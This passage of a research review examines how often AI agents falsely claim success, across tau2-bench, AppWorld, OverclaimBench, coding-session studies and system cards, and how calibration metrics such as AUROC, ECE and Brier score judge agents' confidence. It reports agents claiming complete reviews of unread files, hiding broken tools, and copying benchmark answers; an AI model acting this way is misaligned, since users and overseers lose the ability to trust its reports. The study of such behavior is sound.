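Advani's tau2-bench data, published in June 2026, consisted of 9,876 conversations from the benchmark's public leaderboard, with agents from eight model families. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures using two lists of phrases. The first held claims of completion, such as "successfully", "all set" or a stated refund, and the second held admissions and handoffs, such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". Advani counted a failure as a false success if the closing message matched only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second.

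This gave 616 false successes, which is 35.6% of the failed conversations and 6.2% of all conversations. The share of success claims that were false is unknown, because Advani did not label the closing messages of the 8,146 successful conversations. It was 7.0% if all of those conversations ended in a success claim, and higher if some did not.

The 35.6% rate is uncertain because 361 failures matched both lists or neither. Excluding them raises the rate to 45% (616 of 1,369), and counting them all as false successes raises it to 56%. People who checked 200 of the labels by hand agreed with 91.5% of them, but that sample contained only clear cases. The lists also test only wording, so an agent's truthful report of a refund could count as a false success if the conversation failed for some other reason.

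| Domain | Conversations | Failed | False successes per failed conversation | False successes per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently, while in the other two domains only the agent can change anything. Advani suggests that this checking may suppress false claims, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain of this kind and produced just 15 false successes. Alternatively, agents in telecom conversations may rarely use the listed phrases, even when they succeed. The share of successful telecom conversations that ended in a claim would help to decide between the two explanations.

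The overall figure of 35.6% therefore depends heavily on the mix of domains, and would be about 47% without telecom. The rate also varies widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that an action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

### Runs without a claim, and agents that always claim

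Advani's other result looks much worse. On AppWorld, agents wrote "success" in the status field in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. The models were much older, from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. The figure's denominator is also narrower than the one for tau2-bench.

Advani's 75.8% rate measures how often agents claimed success when they failed and wrote a status. It leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing one. These runs contain no false claims, but any that failed still count as failed attempts. Adding them to the denominator could lower the rate to as little as 28.5%, depending on how many came from the two agent designs that the figure covers. The lower rate would measure how often a failure misleads the user, who can usually see that something is wrong when no report arrives.

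Advani left the other two designs out of the total. They wrote "success" whenever they finished, so they made false claims in 100% of the failed runs they finished, and including them would have raised the total. A company choosing an agent should count them, because its staff would receive those false claims.

Among the runs that Advani kept, the share of failures that agents claimed as successes was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88%, and lowest on the hardest, at 70%. But agents usually fail less often on easy tasks, so false claims as a share of all attempts may not follow the same pattern.

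### Can another model catch the false claims?

Advani also asked five language models to read tau2-bench conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The best model separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. Adding the benchmark's task specification to the prompt did not help. The judges rated conversations with confident closing language as more complete, regardless of the outcome. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not seen in training, but this fell to 0.69 or less when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

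When each method flagged 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, but these results are not directly comparable. The published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test conversations and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of conversations are false successes, flagging 10% of conversations can catch at most about 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect ranking. The judge's 13% is still poor, but much of the gap comes from this difference between the test sets. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false successes, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is stronger evidence that the classifier performs better.

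### False accounts of the work

OverclaimBench, Tosato's file-review test from September 2026, checks agents' accounts of their work against transcripts. It has five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service and a review of a collection of mathematical proofs. In each, the files are short enough for the model to handle all at once. Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five, leaving 1,140 runs.

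A program then searched each run's transcript and counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output. This rule is lenient, because an agent that saw one such line from every file could claim a complete review without being marked as overclaiming. For runs that missed at least one file, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the final response and the saved report and decided whether the agent had admitted that its review was incomplete, failed to mention it, or explicitly claimed a complete review.

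Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs. They admitted it in 152, did not mention it in 213 and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. These false claims occurred in 35.9% of all runs and 52.8% of the incomplete ones. The table also counts the 213 runs where the agent did not mention the gap as misleading.

| Model | Runs | Incomplete runs | Explicit false claims | Per run | Per incomplete run | Misleading, per incomplete run |
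|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 36% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 39% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 44% | 56% | 96% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 8% | 10% | 76% |
| All 12 models | 1,140 | 774 | 409 | 36% | 53% | 80% |

Whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna ranks better depends on the denominator. Fable 5 made fewer false claims in total but more per incomplete run, because it had fewer incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 looks by far the most honest if only explicit claims count. But in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs it did not mention that the work was incomplete, and when these omissions are also counted, it is about level with Fable 5.

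The rate per claim is also high. Agents opened every file in only 366 runs, so at most 366 claims of a complete review could have been true. More than half of all such claims were therefore false.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Tosato either required or prohibited delegating work to subagents, which are additional agents started by the main one. Requiring delegation led to more complete reviews. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model. If delegation makes enough additional reviews complete, users can receive fewer misleading reports even though the rate per incomplete review goes up.

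Tosato planted defects in the files to see whether false accounts of the work mattered for the result. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The agents that made false claims still found 42%, so a false account did not always mean a bad review. Agents that admitted their review had gaps missed 77%, but their users knew it was incomplete.

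These rates come from demanding tasks. Tosato used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaiming. Tosato warns against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

### Why the rate in real coding sessions is so much lower

Zhang's study for Transluce, published in August 2026, found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rate was 0.1%.

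This rate differs from OverclaimBench's partly because its denominator is all sessions, including those where the work went well. In Advani's data, dividing by all conversations instead of failed ones cut the rate by a factor of almost six. The other large difference is that this rate counts only severe overselling. A language model judged each transcript and counted overselling as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. An agent that mistakenly said a small fix was finished would probably not qualify. Zhang also designed the scoring rules to avoid false alarms in the severe category.

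The judge saw only the transcript and could not check the outcome independently. If an agent's repair failed but nothing in the transcript showed it, the judge would not have counted the agent's claim of success as false. The sessions were also ordinary ones, not chosen for their difficulty as the OverclaimBench scenarios were. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes. The gap between 1.8% and 0.1% under the same scoring rules suggests that the users and their tasks matter a great deal. Zhang advises against comparing models on these data, because each model worked on a different set of sessions.

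Tosato cites work by Tang and colleagues, who found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior in 20,574 real-world coding sessions. The denominator is episodes of misaligned behavior, so the rate would rise if other kinds of misbehavior became rarer and inaccurate reporting stayed as common.

### The rates that developers publish

AI developers now include tests of this kind in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the tasks would normally require a web search but the search tool does not work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra did not mention the broken tool in its final response on 1.6% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are divided by all the tasks in the test. Because the tool was broken in every task, they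 are closest to rates per failed attempt, although an agent might still answer some questions correctly from memory.

The drop from 77.8% to 1.6% is large, but it was measured in only one narrow situation. OpenAI had earlier reported that its o3 model made fewer false claims after being trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for admitting failure. Tosato still found that 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, were misleading. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by the news site Transformer, did not find it encouraging that several specific kinds of misbehavior had fallen from high rates in GPT-5.6 to about zero in Astra.

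The same card also gives rates with a different denominator, from a test of misleading final responses on coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose these tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonesty, and says the rates should not be taken as estimates for normal use.

The other result comes from a simulation of 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains that overclaiming success is usually a low-severity problem, so the 0.063% leaves out most false success claims. Low-severity flags appeared on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these aren't rates of false success claims either, because the flags also cover many other kinds of behavior, such as ignoring instructions.

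For ordinary chat, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often the model will misrepresent whether it has completed its work, per 100,000 conversation turns. It predicts a rate about 30% lower than GPT-5.5's. Because many chat turns involve no task, the rate would be low even if the model often misrepresented its work on the turns that do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, has a section on "blocker deception". In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report by the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline does not say what Astra is being compared with. A doubling could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, and how many more false claims a user would see also depends on how often the model fails.

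Tosato notes that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims". Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes one of these cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as giving a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the 4.6% is a share of all summaries, the share among summaries of failed work could be several times higher. If all the summaries describe flawed work, 4.6% is already the rate per failed attempt, which is a much better result.

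## Several measures applied to the same agents

A rate of false claims, an AUROC and a Brier score can each rank a different agent first, so it helps to compute several measures on the same runs. Kaddour and colleagues used AUROC, ECE, the Brier score and the signed gap to judge agents' estimates of their success at software repairs. A team at Princeton University reported AUROC, ECE and Brier scores for 15 models on two other benchmarks.

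### Estimates before and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer versions, attempt the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Separate agents estimated the chance of success. One saw only the task and the original code, a second reviewed the finished repair, and a third reviewed the same repair after being told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps.

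| Model (success rate) | Estimate | AUROC | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 0.62 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | Standard review | 0.58 | +0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Bug-finding review | 0.55 | +0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 0.53 | +0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Standard review | 0.51 | +0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
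| | Bug-finding review | 0.57 | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 0.64 | +0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | Standard review | 0.55 | +0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | Bug-finding review | 0.64 | +0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every method was overconfident on average, but which one was best depends on the measure. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding review had the best ECE and Brier score but the worst AUROC. The estimate made before the work had a higher AUROC than the standard review for all three models, although it used less information. With 100 tasks per model, none of these three differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract does not mention this.

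The disagreement between AUROC and ECE was sharper when two estimates were combined. Taking the higher of the first estimate and the standard review gave the best AUROC of any method for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the worst ECE (0.44 and 0.46). This combination would suit only a user who can use past outcomes to correct its inflated estimates.

Kaddour and colleagues do not compare their agents with a constant forecast, but the success rates they report are enough to calculate how one would score. Forecasting each agent's overall success rate on every task would give Brier scores of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. These are better (lower) than every score in the table, so every skill score is negative. Claude's bug-finding review came closest, with a Brier score about 30% higher than the constant forecast's.

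Gemini's standard review did about as well as random answers would. Its AUROC was 0.51, its ECE 0.66 and its Brier score 0.65. An agent that gave a success probability of 1 on a randomly chosen 77% of the tasks and 0 on the rest would have an expected AUROC of 0.5, and an expected ECE and Brier score of about 0.65 each.

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether models were simply favoring their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT reviewers rated GPT's repairs 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's. But Gemini reviewers also rated GPT's repairs higher, by 19 points, and the estimates were too high for every pairing of reviewer and repair model. Agreement between models was also a poor sign of accuracy. Before work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

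### Falling confidence during the work

Average confidence was measured at three checkpoints during the work. From the first, at 25% of the steps, to the last, at 75%, it fell from 0.67 to 0.47 for GPT and from 0.58 to 0.17 for Claude. The ECE improved as average confidence approached the success rate. It reached 0.19 for both models, at the 75% checkpoint for GPT and the middle one for Claude, which is lower than any figure for either model in the table above.

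The AUROC at those two points was only 0.53 and 0.52. Confidence was falling on both successes and failures, and Claude's fell further on successful attempts (by 0.46) than on failed ones (by 0.38). An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped good runs about as readily as bad ones. By the last checkpoint, Claude's average confidence had fallen from above the success rate to 10 points below it.

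Gemini showed the opposite pattern. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last checkpoints, but it was still so overconfident that its ECE was 0.54. Ranking the models by ECE alone would make Gemini's estimates look the least useful at that stage, even though they were the only ones that did much to distinguish successes from failures.

### Does looking for bugs add information?

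In one task, a repair was supposed to make a book identifier appear in the catalog OpenLibrary, but it failed. The standard reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

That reviewer had learned something about the work it reviewed, but a lower ECE across 100 tasks does not show that bug-finding reviewers usually do. An overconfident agent can improve its ECE just by lowering every estimate. Suppose agent B from the shared example subtracted 0.45 from each of its confidences, stating 0.5 and 0.3 instead of 0.95 and 0.75. Its ECE would fall from 0.45 to 0.20 and its Brier score from 0.39 to 0.19, but its AUROC would stay at 0.8125 and its user would be no better at finding the failures.

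To tell the two effects apart, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted the bug-finding estimate from the standard one for each repair, then averaged the differences separately for successes and failures. If the average drop is larger for failures, the bug-finding prompt added information, but if it is similar in both groups, the prompt only shifted the estimates.

Their Brier scores allow a second check. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which equals the square of the signed gap plus the variance of the differences. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate changes only the signed gap. On this basis, the last column of the table shows how much of the improvement in the Brier score came from the lower average confidence alone.

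| Model | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | Improvement in Brier score | Part due to the lower average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

For GPT, both checks suggest only a shift in the estimates. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes, and AUROC rose too, so the prompt may have added information. But the difference between the two drops could be due to chance for either model (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18). Gemini's Brier score also improved no more than the shift alone would explain, because its estimates became more scattered as well as better ordered. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per repair, compared with $0.23 for the standard one, and for GPT, at least, the extra money seems to have bought only a correction that could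 have been made with arithmetic.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's standard reviews. This method fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to convert stated confidence into a probability of success. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the bug-finding review's 0.30.

They do not say whether they fitted the curve and scored it on the same tasks. If they did, a very low ECE was almost guaranteed, because the fit makes the average confidence match the success rate. With an AUROC of only 0.58, the curve would also be fairly flat, with most estimates near 35%, much as agent A states 0.4 on everything. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate about four points away from even a perfect forecast. The ECE of 0.01 is therefore good evidence that the problem was mostly one of scale, but it probably overstates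 how well the same curve would do on new tasks.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) made a similar comparison using cross-validation, which scores each correction on runs not used to fit it. The agents answered questions by writing Python code to use tools, and their starting confidence came from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its last step. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, temperature scaling (a correction with one adjustable number) cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.14 but left the AUROC at 0.61.

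They then fitted a simple statistical model to up to 48 features of the whole run, such as how the word probabilities changed from step to step. This gave an ECE of 0.10 and raised the AUROC to 0.71. Rescaling can therefore work on unseen runs, but the improvement in ranking came from new evidence about each run. The gain was smaller on HLE, a harder set of questions, where the ECE fell to 0.03 but the AUROC reached only 0.64. The method also needs word probabilities, which many providers of leading models don't share.

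### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) relied on a number from the agent itself, which an ordinary user can also get. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, counting GPT-5.2 twice because they ran it at two reasoning settings. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench.

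Each agent attempted each task five times. After finishing, it saw its whole conversation history again and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. If a program could not read a number in the reply, it substituted one based on the number of errors in the run, so some ratings may not be the agents' own.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, though success rates rose over the same period and could explain part of the improvement. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages on the team's Princeton website show how large the change on tau-bench was. The site subtracts ECE and Brier scores from 1 so that higher is better, and the table converts them back.

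| Model | Released | Success rate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Despite the lack of progress on GAIA, agents there were not necessarily worse at recognizing their failures. Half of the 15 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA had an AUROC of 0.75 or more, which is higher than GPT-5.5's on tau-bench. But the most successful agent, which answered 79.2% of the questions correctly, had the lowest AUROC, 0.57.

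The improvement on tau-bench is also less certain than the headline result suggests. In the notes to their detailed plots, Rabanser and colleagues write that for most models on tau-bench, accepting only the work a model was more confident about was no better than accepting work at random, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 the only exceptions. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with that description. All these tau-bench results come from just 26 tasks.

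### The Brier score as a summary

Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures into an overall reliability score. For the part they call predictability, they use 1 minus the Brier score and keep ECE and AUROC as supporting detail. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that the Brier score already covers calibration and discrimination. This is a reasonable choice if there has to be one number. Unlike ECE, the Brier score doesn't give full marks to an agent that states its overall success rate every time, and unlike AUROC, it penalizes overconfidence.

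The Brier score depends on how often an agent succeeds, although the team presents its measures as independent of that. If an agent states 100% confidence on every task, its Brier score equals its failure rate, so its predictability equals its success rate. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 tau-bench tasks, one agent with an AUROC of 0.52 succeeded 80.8% of the time and had a predictability of 0.81, almost exactly what it would have scored by stating 100% every time.

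Comparing each agent with a constant forecast removes much of this effect. GPT-5.5's predictability was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.837 it would have scored by forecasting a 79.5% chance of success on every attempt. On GAIA, 12 of the 15 agents scored clearly below a constant forecast, two scored above it and one was level with it. Princeton publishes the success rates needed for this comparison but not the comparison itself.

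The AUROC formula printed in the paper counts only pairs in which the successful run has strictly higher confidence than the failed one, so ties earn no credit. The *Methodology* page gives ties half credit, which fits the published results better. The agent with the AUROC of 0.52 seems to have stated nearly full confidence on almost every run, which would leave many pairs tied. Without credit for ties, its AUROC would probably have been far below 0.5.

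### When the grade is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench because earlier researchers had found faults in the other 24. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, and some tasks required actions on dates that had already passed.

An agent that handles such a task correctly, and says so with confidence, gets a failing grade and so looks overconfident because of someone else's mistake. Princeton also publishes results for all 50 tasks, which show how much this can matter. For each list of tasks, the table gives the average over the 13 agents and the figures for one of them, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page and its counterpart for the 26 tasks.

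| Agents | Tasks | Success rate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 | All 50 | 44% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Average of 13 | Corrected 26 | 62% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | All 50 | 52% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Corrected 26 | 68% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

If GPT-5.2 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84% on the full set and 87% on the corrected one, so its ECE fell mainly because its success rate rose. However, the Princeton team removed the faulty tasks rather than regrading them. Some of the removed tasks may also have been harder, so the table does not isolate the effect of bad grades.

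Agent C is perfectly calibrated, so it shows that effect in isolation. Suppose the check wrongly fails one in five of the agent's successes. The 50 tasks where it states 0.7 then appear to include 28 successes instead of 35, and the 50 where it states 0.1 appear to include 4 instead of 5, so the measured success rates are 56% and 8%. The agent's ECE rises from 0 to 0.08 and its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.17, though its work and stated confidence haven't changed.

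Its AUROC also falls, from 0.81 to 0.78. Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5, and the size of the effect follows from the definition. Let a be the share of graded successes that really failed, and b the share of graded failures that really succeeded. Draw one graded success and one graded failure at random. If the errors are unrelated to confidence among attempts with the same true outcome, there are three possibilities:

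- Both grades are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The graded success then ranks higher with probability AUROC, the true value.
- Both grades are wrong, with probability ab. The pair is reversed, so the probability is 1 − AUROC.
- Only one grade is wrong. The two attempts really had the same outcome, so the probability is ½.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − ½)

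In the example, every success grade is correct and 8 of the 68 failure grades are wrong, so a = 0 and b = 8/68. The measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.882 × 0.3125, or about 0.776.

The formula helps to explain why the average AUROC in the Princeton data barely changed while the average ECE fell by 0.14. Most of the 13 agents had an AUROC close to 0.5 on the corrected tasks, so grading errors could have changed it only slightly. GPT-5.2 was an exception, as its distance from 0.5 roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.25. Grading errors alone could explain that only if about half of its graded failures on the full set were actually successes. That would be roughly three quarters of its graded failures on the 24 faulty tasks, which is possible but high, so the change of tasks probably contributed too.

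Grading errors also affect studies that use a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues used a judge that agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of the cases they checked. If 7% of the grades were wrong in each direction, an AUROC of 0.75 would be measured as about 0.72.

Judging errors that depend on the agent's confidence can distort the results more. If a judge tends to pass work that comes with a confident report, as Advani's judges did, its mistaken passes go to the attempts the agent was surest about. This inflates the agent's measured AUROC and understates its overconfidence.

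An agent can also pass a task without doing it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes how agents working on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answer or find the answer in an online copy of the benchmark. An agent that copies an answer has good reason to be confident in it, so these runs improve its measured calibration without showing that it can judge its own work. The team blocked these routes before producing the final results.

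## Easy and hard task sets: when almost every attempt succeeds or fails

An agent's ECE and Brier score depend heavily on how often it succeeds, even when every grade is correct. Two hypothetical agents that can't tell their successes from their failures show how much. One states a confidence of 1 on every attempt, and the other always states its overall success rate.

| Success rate | Always states 1: ECE | Always states 1: Brier score | Always states success rate: ECE | Always states success rate: Brier score | AUROC of both |
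|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.5 |

The first agent's ECE and Brier score both equal its failure rate. Both fall from 0.95 on the hardest set to 0.05 on the easiest, though the agent reports the same confidence throughout. On the easiest set, its Brier score is almost as good as that of the second agent, which is perfectly calibrated.

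In one sense the first agent is better calibrated on easy tasks, because a user who believes its 100% confidence is wrong only one time in 20. But an agent can become better calibrated in this sense just by solving more tasks, without getting any better at judging its own work.

### Are newer models better calibrated?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the better calibration of recent models may result from deliberate optimization in training. They also consider the objection that a model with 100% accuracy is trivially calibrated, since it can always claim certainty, and answer that current models are far from perfect accuracy. But if an overconfident agent's average confidence stays the same, each percentage point it gains in success rate lowers its ECE by one point, at any level of accuracy.

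Their own tau-bench results fit this explanation. They describe all the agents there as severely overconfident. If the agents were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals their success rate plus their ECE, which is between 0.87 and 0.91 for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the success rate rose by 59 percentage points and the ECE fell by 56, so average confidence rose by only about 3 points.

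GAIA offers better evidence that the confidence models report has really changed. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, and no agent answered more than 79.2% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence must have been below 79.2%. A rising success rate can't explain confidence that low. Claims that a new model is better calibrated would be much easier to judge if developers published its average confidence and success rate with the ECE.

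### The same agent on easier tasks

Agent C, from the shared example, is perfectly calibrated on its 100 tasks. It states a confidence of 0.7 on 87.5% of its successes and 25% of its failures, and 0.1 on the rest. Suppose it gets 100 easier tasks and succeeds on 80, and these percentages stay the same. It then states 0.7 on 70 successes and 5 failures, so it succeeds on 93% of those tasks. It states 0.1 on 10 successes and 15 failures, so it succeeds on 40% of those. Agent C is now underconfident in both groups, with an ECE of 0.75 × 0.233 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.25.

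The table adds a third set, on which the agent succeeds 95% of the time. The skill score compares the Brier score with that of a constant forecast.

| Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.8125 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.8125 |
| 95% | 0.34 | 0.18 | −2.74 | 0.8125 |

Someone who corrected an agent's confidence on a hard benchmark and then used the agent for routine work would run into this problem. If they know the new success rate, they can fix it by multiplying the odds of success in each group by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Here the overall odds go from 40:60 to 80:20, a sixfold increase. A confidence of 0.7 means odds of 7:3, which become 14:1, or 93%. A confidence of 0.1 becomes 40%.

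The proportion of successes doesn't affect AUROC as long as neither the distribution of confidence among successes nor that among failures changes.

### When harder tasks change the AUROC

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against assuming that a ROC curve stays the same when the share of positive cases changes. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that it depends on what causes what. When an infection spreads, it should still produce the same symptoms in the same proportions, so a test based on symptoms keeps its ROC curve. In Webb and Ting's example, someone plays golf only if the weather is pleasant and they are free. These conditions determine the outcome, so a change in how often the person plays usually means that the conditions have changed too.

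Agents' tasks look more like the golf example, at least when agents state their confidence before starting work. A harder task set has a higher failure rate because its tasks are different, and the features that make them harder may also affect the agent's confidence. Confidence stated afterwards can also depend on symptoms of failure, such as an error message, but harder tasks may produce different symptoms.

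According to both papers, the ROC curve can change if a class contains several subgroups and some grow faster than others. Suppose agent C gets 60 tasks beyond the original 100 and fails all 60, which lowers its success rate to 25%. If the new failures are subtle bugs and it states a confidence of 0.7 on each, its AUROC drops from 0.8125 to 0.625. If the new tasks are obviously impossible and it states 0.1 on each, its AUROC rises to 0.875. The agent's overall success rate and its confidence on the original tasks are the same in both cases.

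*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors in tool calls, recommends AUROC for comparing models with different error rates and describes it as invariant to class imbalance. That is true when only the proportion of errors changes. But models with different error rates usually also make different kinds of errors, and some kinds are easier to detect.

### Skill scores and class-balanced scores

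In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested programs that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. They point out that a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so ranking models by predictability alone would put it first. They also consider the Brier score inconvenient for comparing models because its scale depends on the success rate. One of their alternatives is a transformation by Winkler that has the same maximum and zero point as the skill score.

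The skill score removes the advantage of the agent that always states its success rate, which gets 0 on every task set. But an agent that always states 1 still scores very differently depending on task difficulty. Its skill score is 1 − 1/s, where s is the success rate, so it rises from −19 at 5% to −1 at 50% and −0.05 at 95%. Agent C's skill score also changed as its tasks got easier. A skill score shows whether an agent beats a constant forecast on one set of tasks, but comparisons across sets still reflect task difficulty as well as self-knowledge.

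Rare failures also have little effect on an average. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* warns that the Brier score can therefore favor naive systems when one outcome is much more common. For example, an agent might succeed on 95 of 100 tasks. It states a success probability of 0 for four of its five failures and ten of its successes, and a probability of 1 for the other 86 attempts. A reviewer who checked only the 14 attempts given a 0 would find four of the five failures. Yet the agent's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.11, more than twice the 0.0475 it would get by stating 0.95 every time.

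Averaging the squared errors separately for successes and failures avoids this. The agent that flags 14 attempts averages 0.11 on successes and 0.20 on failures. An agent that always states 0.95 averages 0.0025 on successes and 0.90 on failures, even though its overall score is only 0.0475. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that trained classifiers systematically underestimate the probability of the rarer class. If an agent that usually succeeds had the same bias, it would be too confident when it fails, and the separate score for failures would show this.

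Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that a score built from these two averages and the success rate is unaffected by a change in the success rate only if it depends on the two averages alone. The proof relies on the same assumption that keeps AUROC stable. For agent C the averages are 0.18 on successes and 0.13 on failures, at all three success rates. A reader who has both numbers can also work out the Brier score for another mix of outcomes:

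Brier score = s × (average on successes) + (1 − s) × (average on failures)

With s at 0.8, this gives agent C's score of 0.17.

The class-balanced Brier score gives the two averages equal weight. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for evaluating models, includes it among its standard measures. Agent C scores 0.155 on all three task sets. On the set with five failures, the agent that flags 14 attempts scores about 0.15 and the one that always states 0.95 scores 0.45, so the more useful agent gets the better, lower score.

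The price is that honest reporting no longer gives the best expected score. Equal weighting multiplies the influence of each success by 1/s and of each failure by 1/(1 − s), up to a common factor. If an agent believes its chance of success is p, it then does best by stating

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + s(1 − p))

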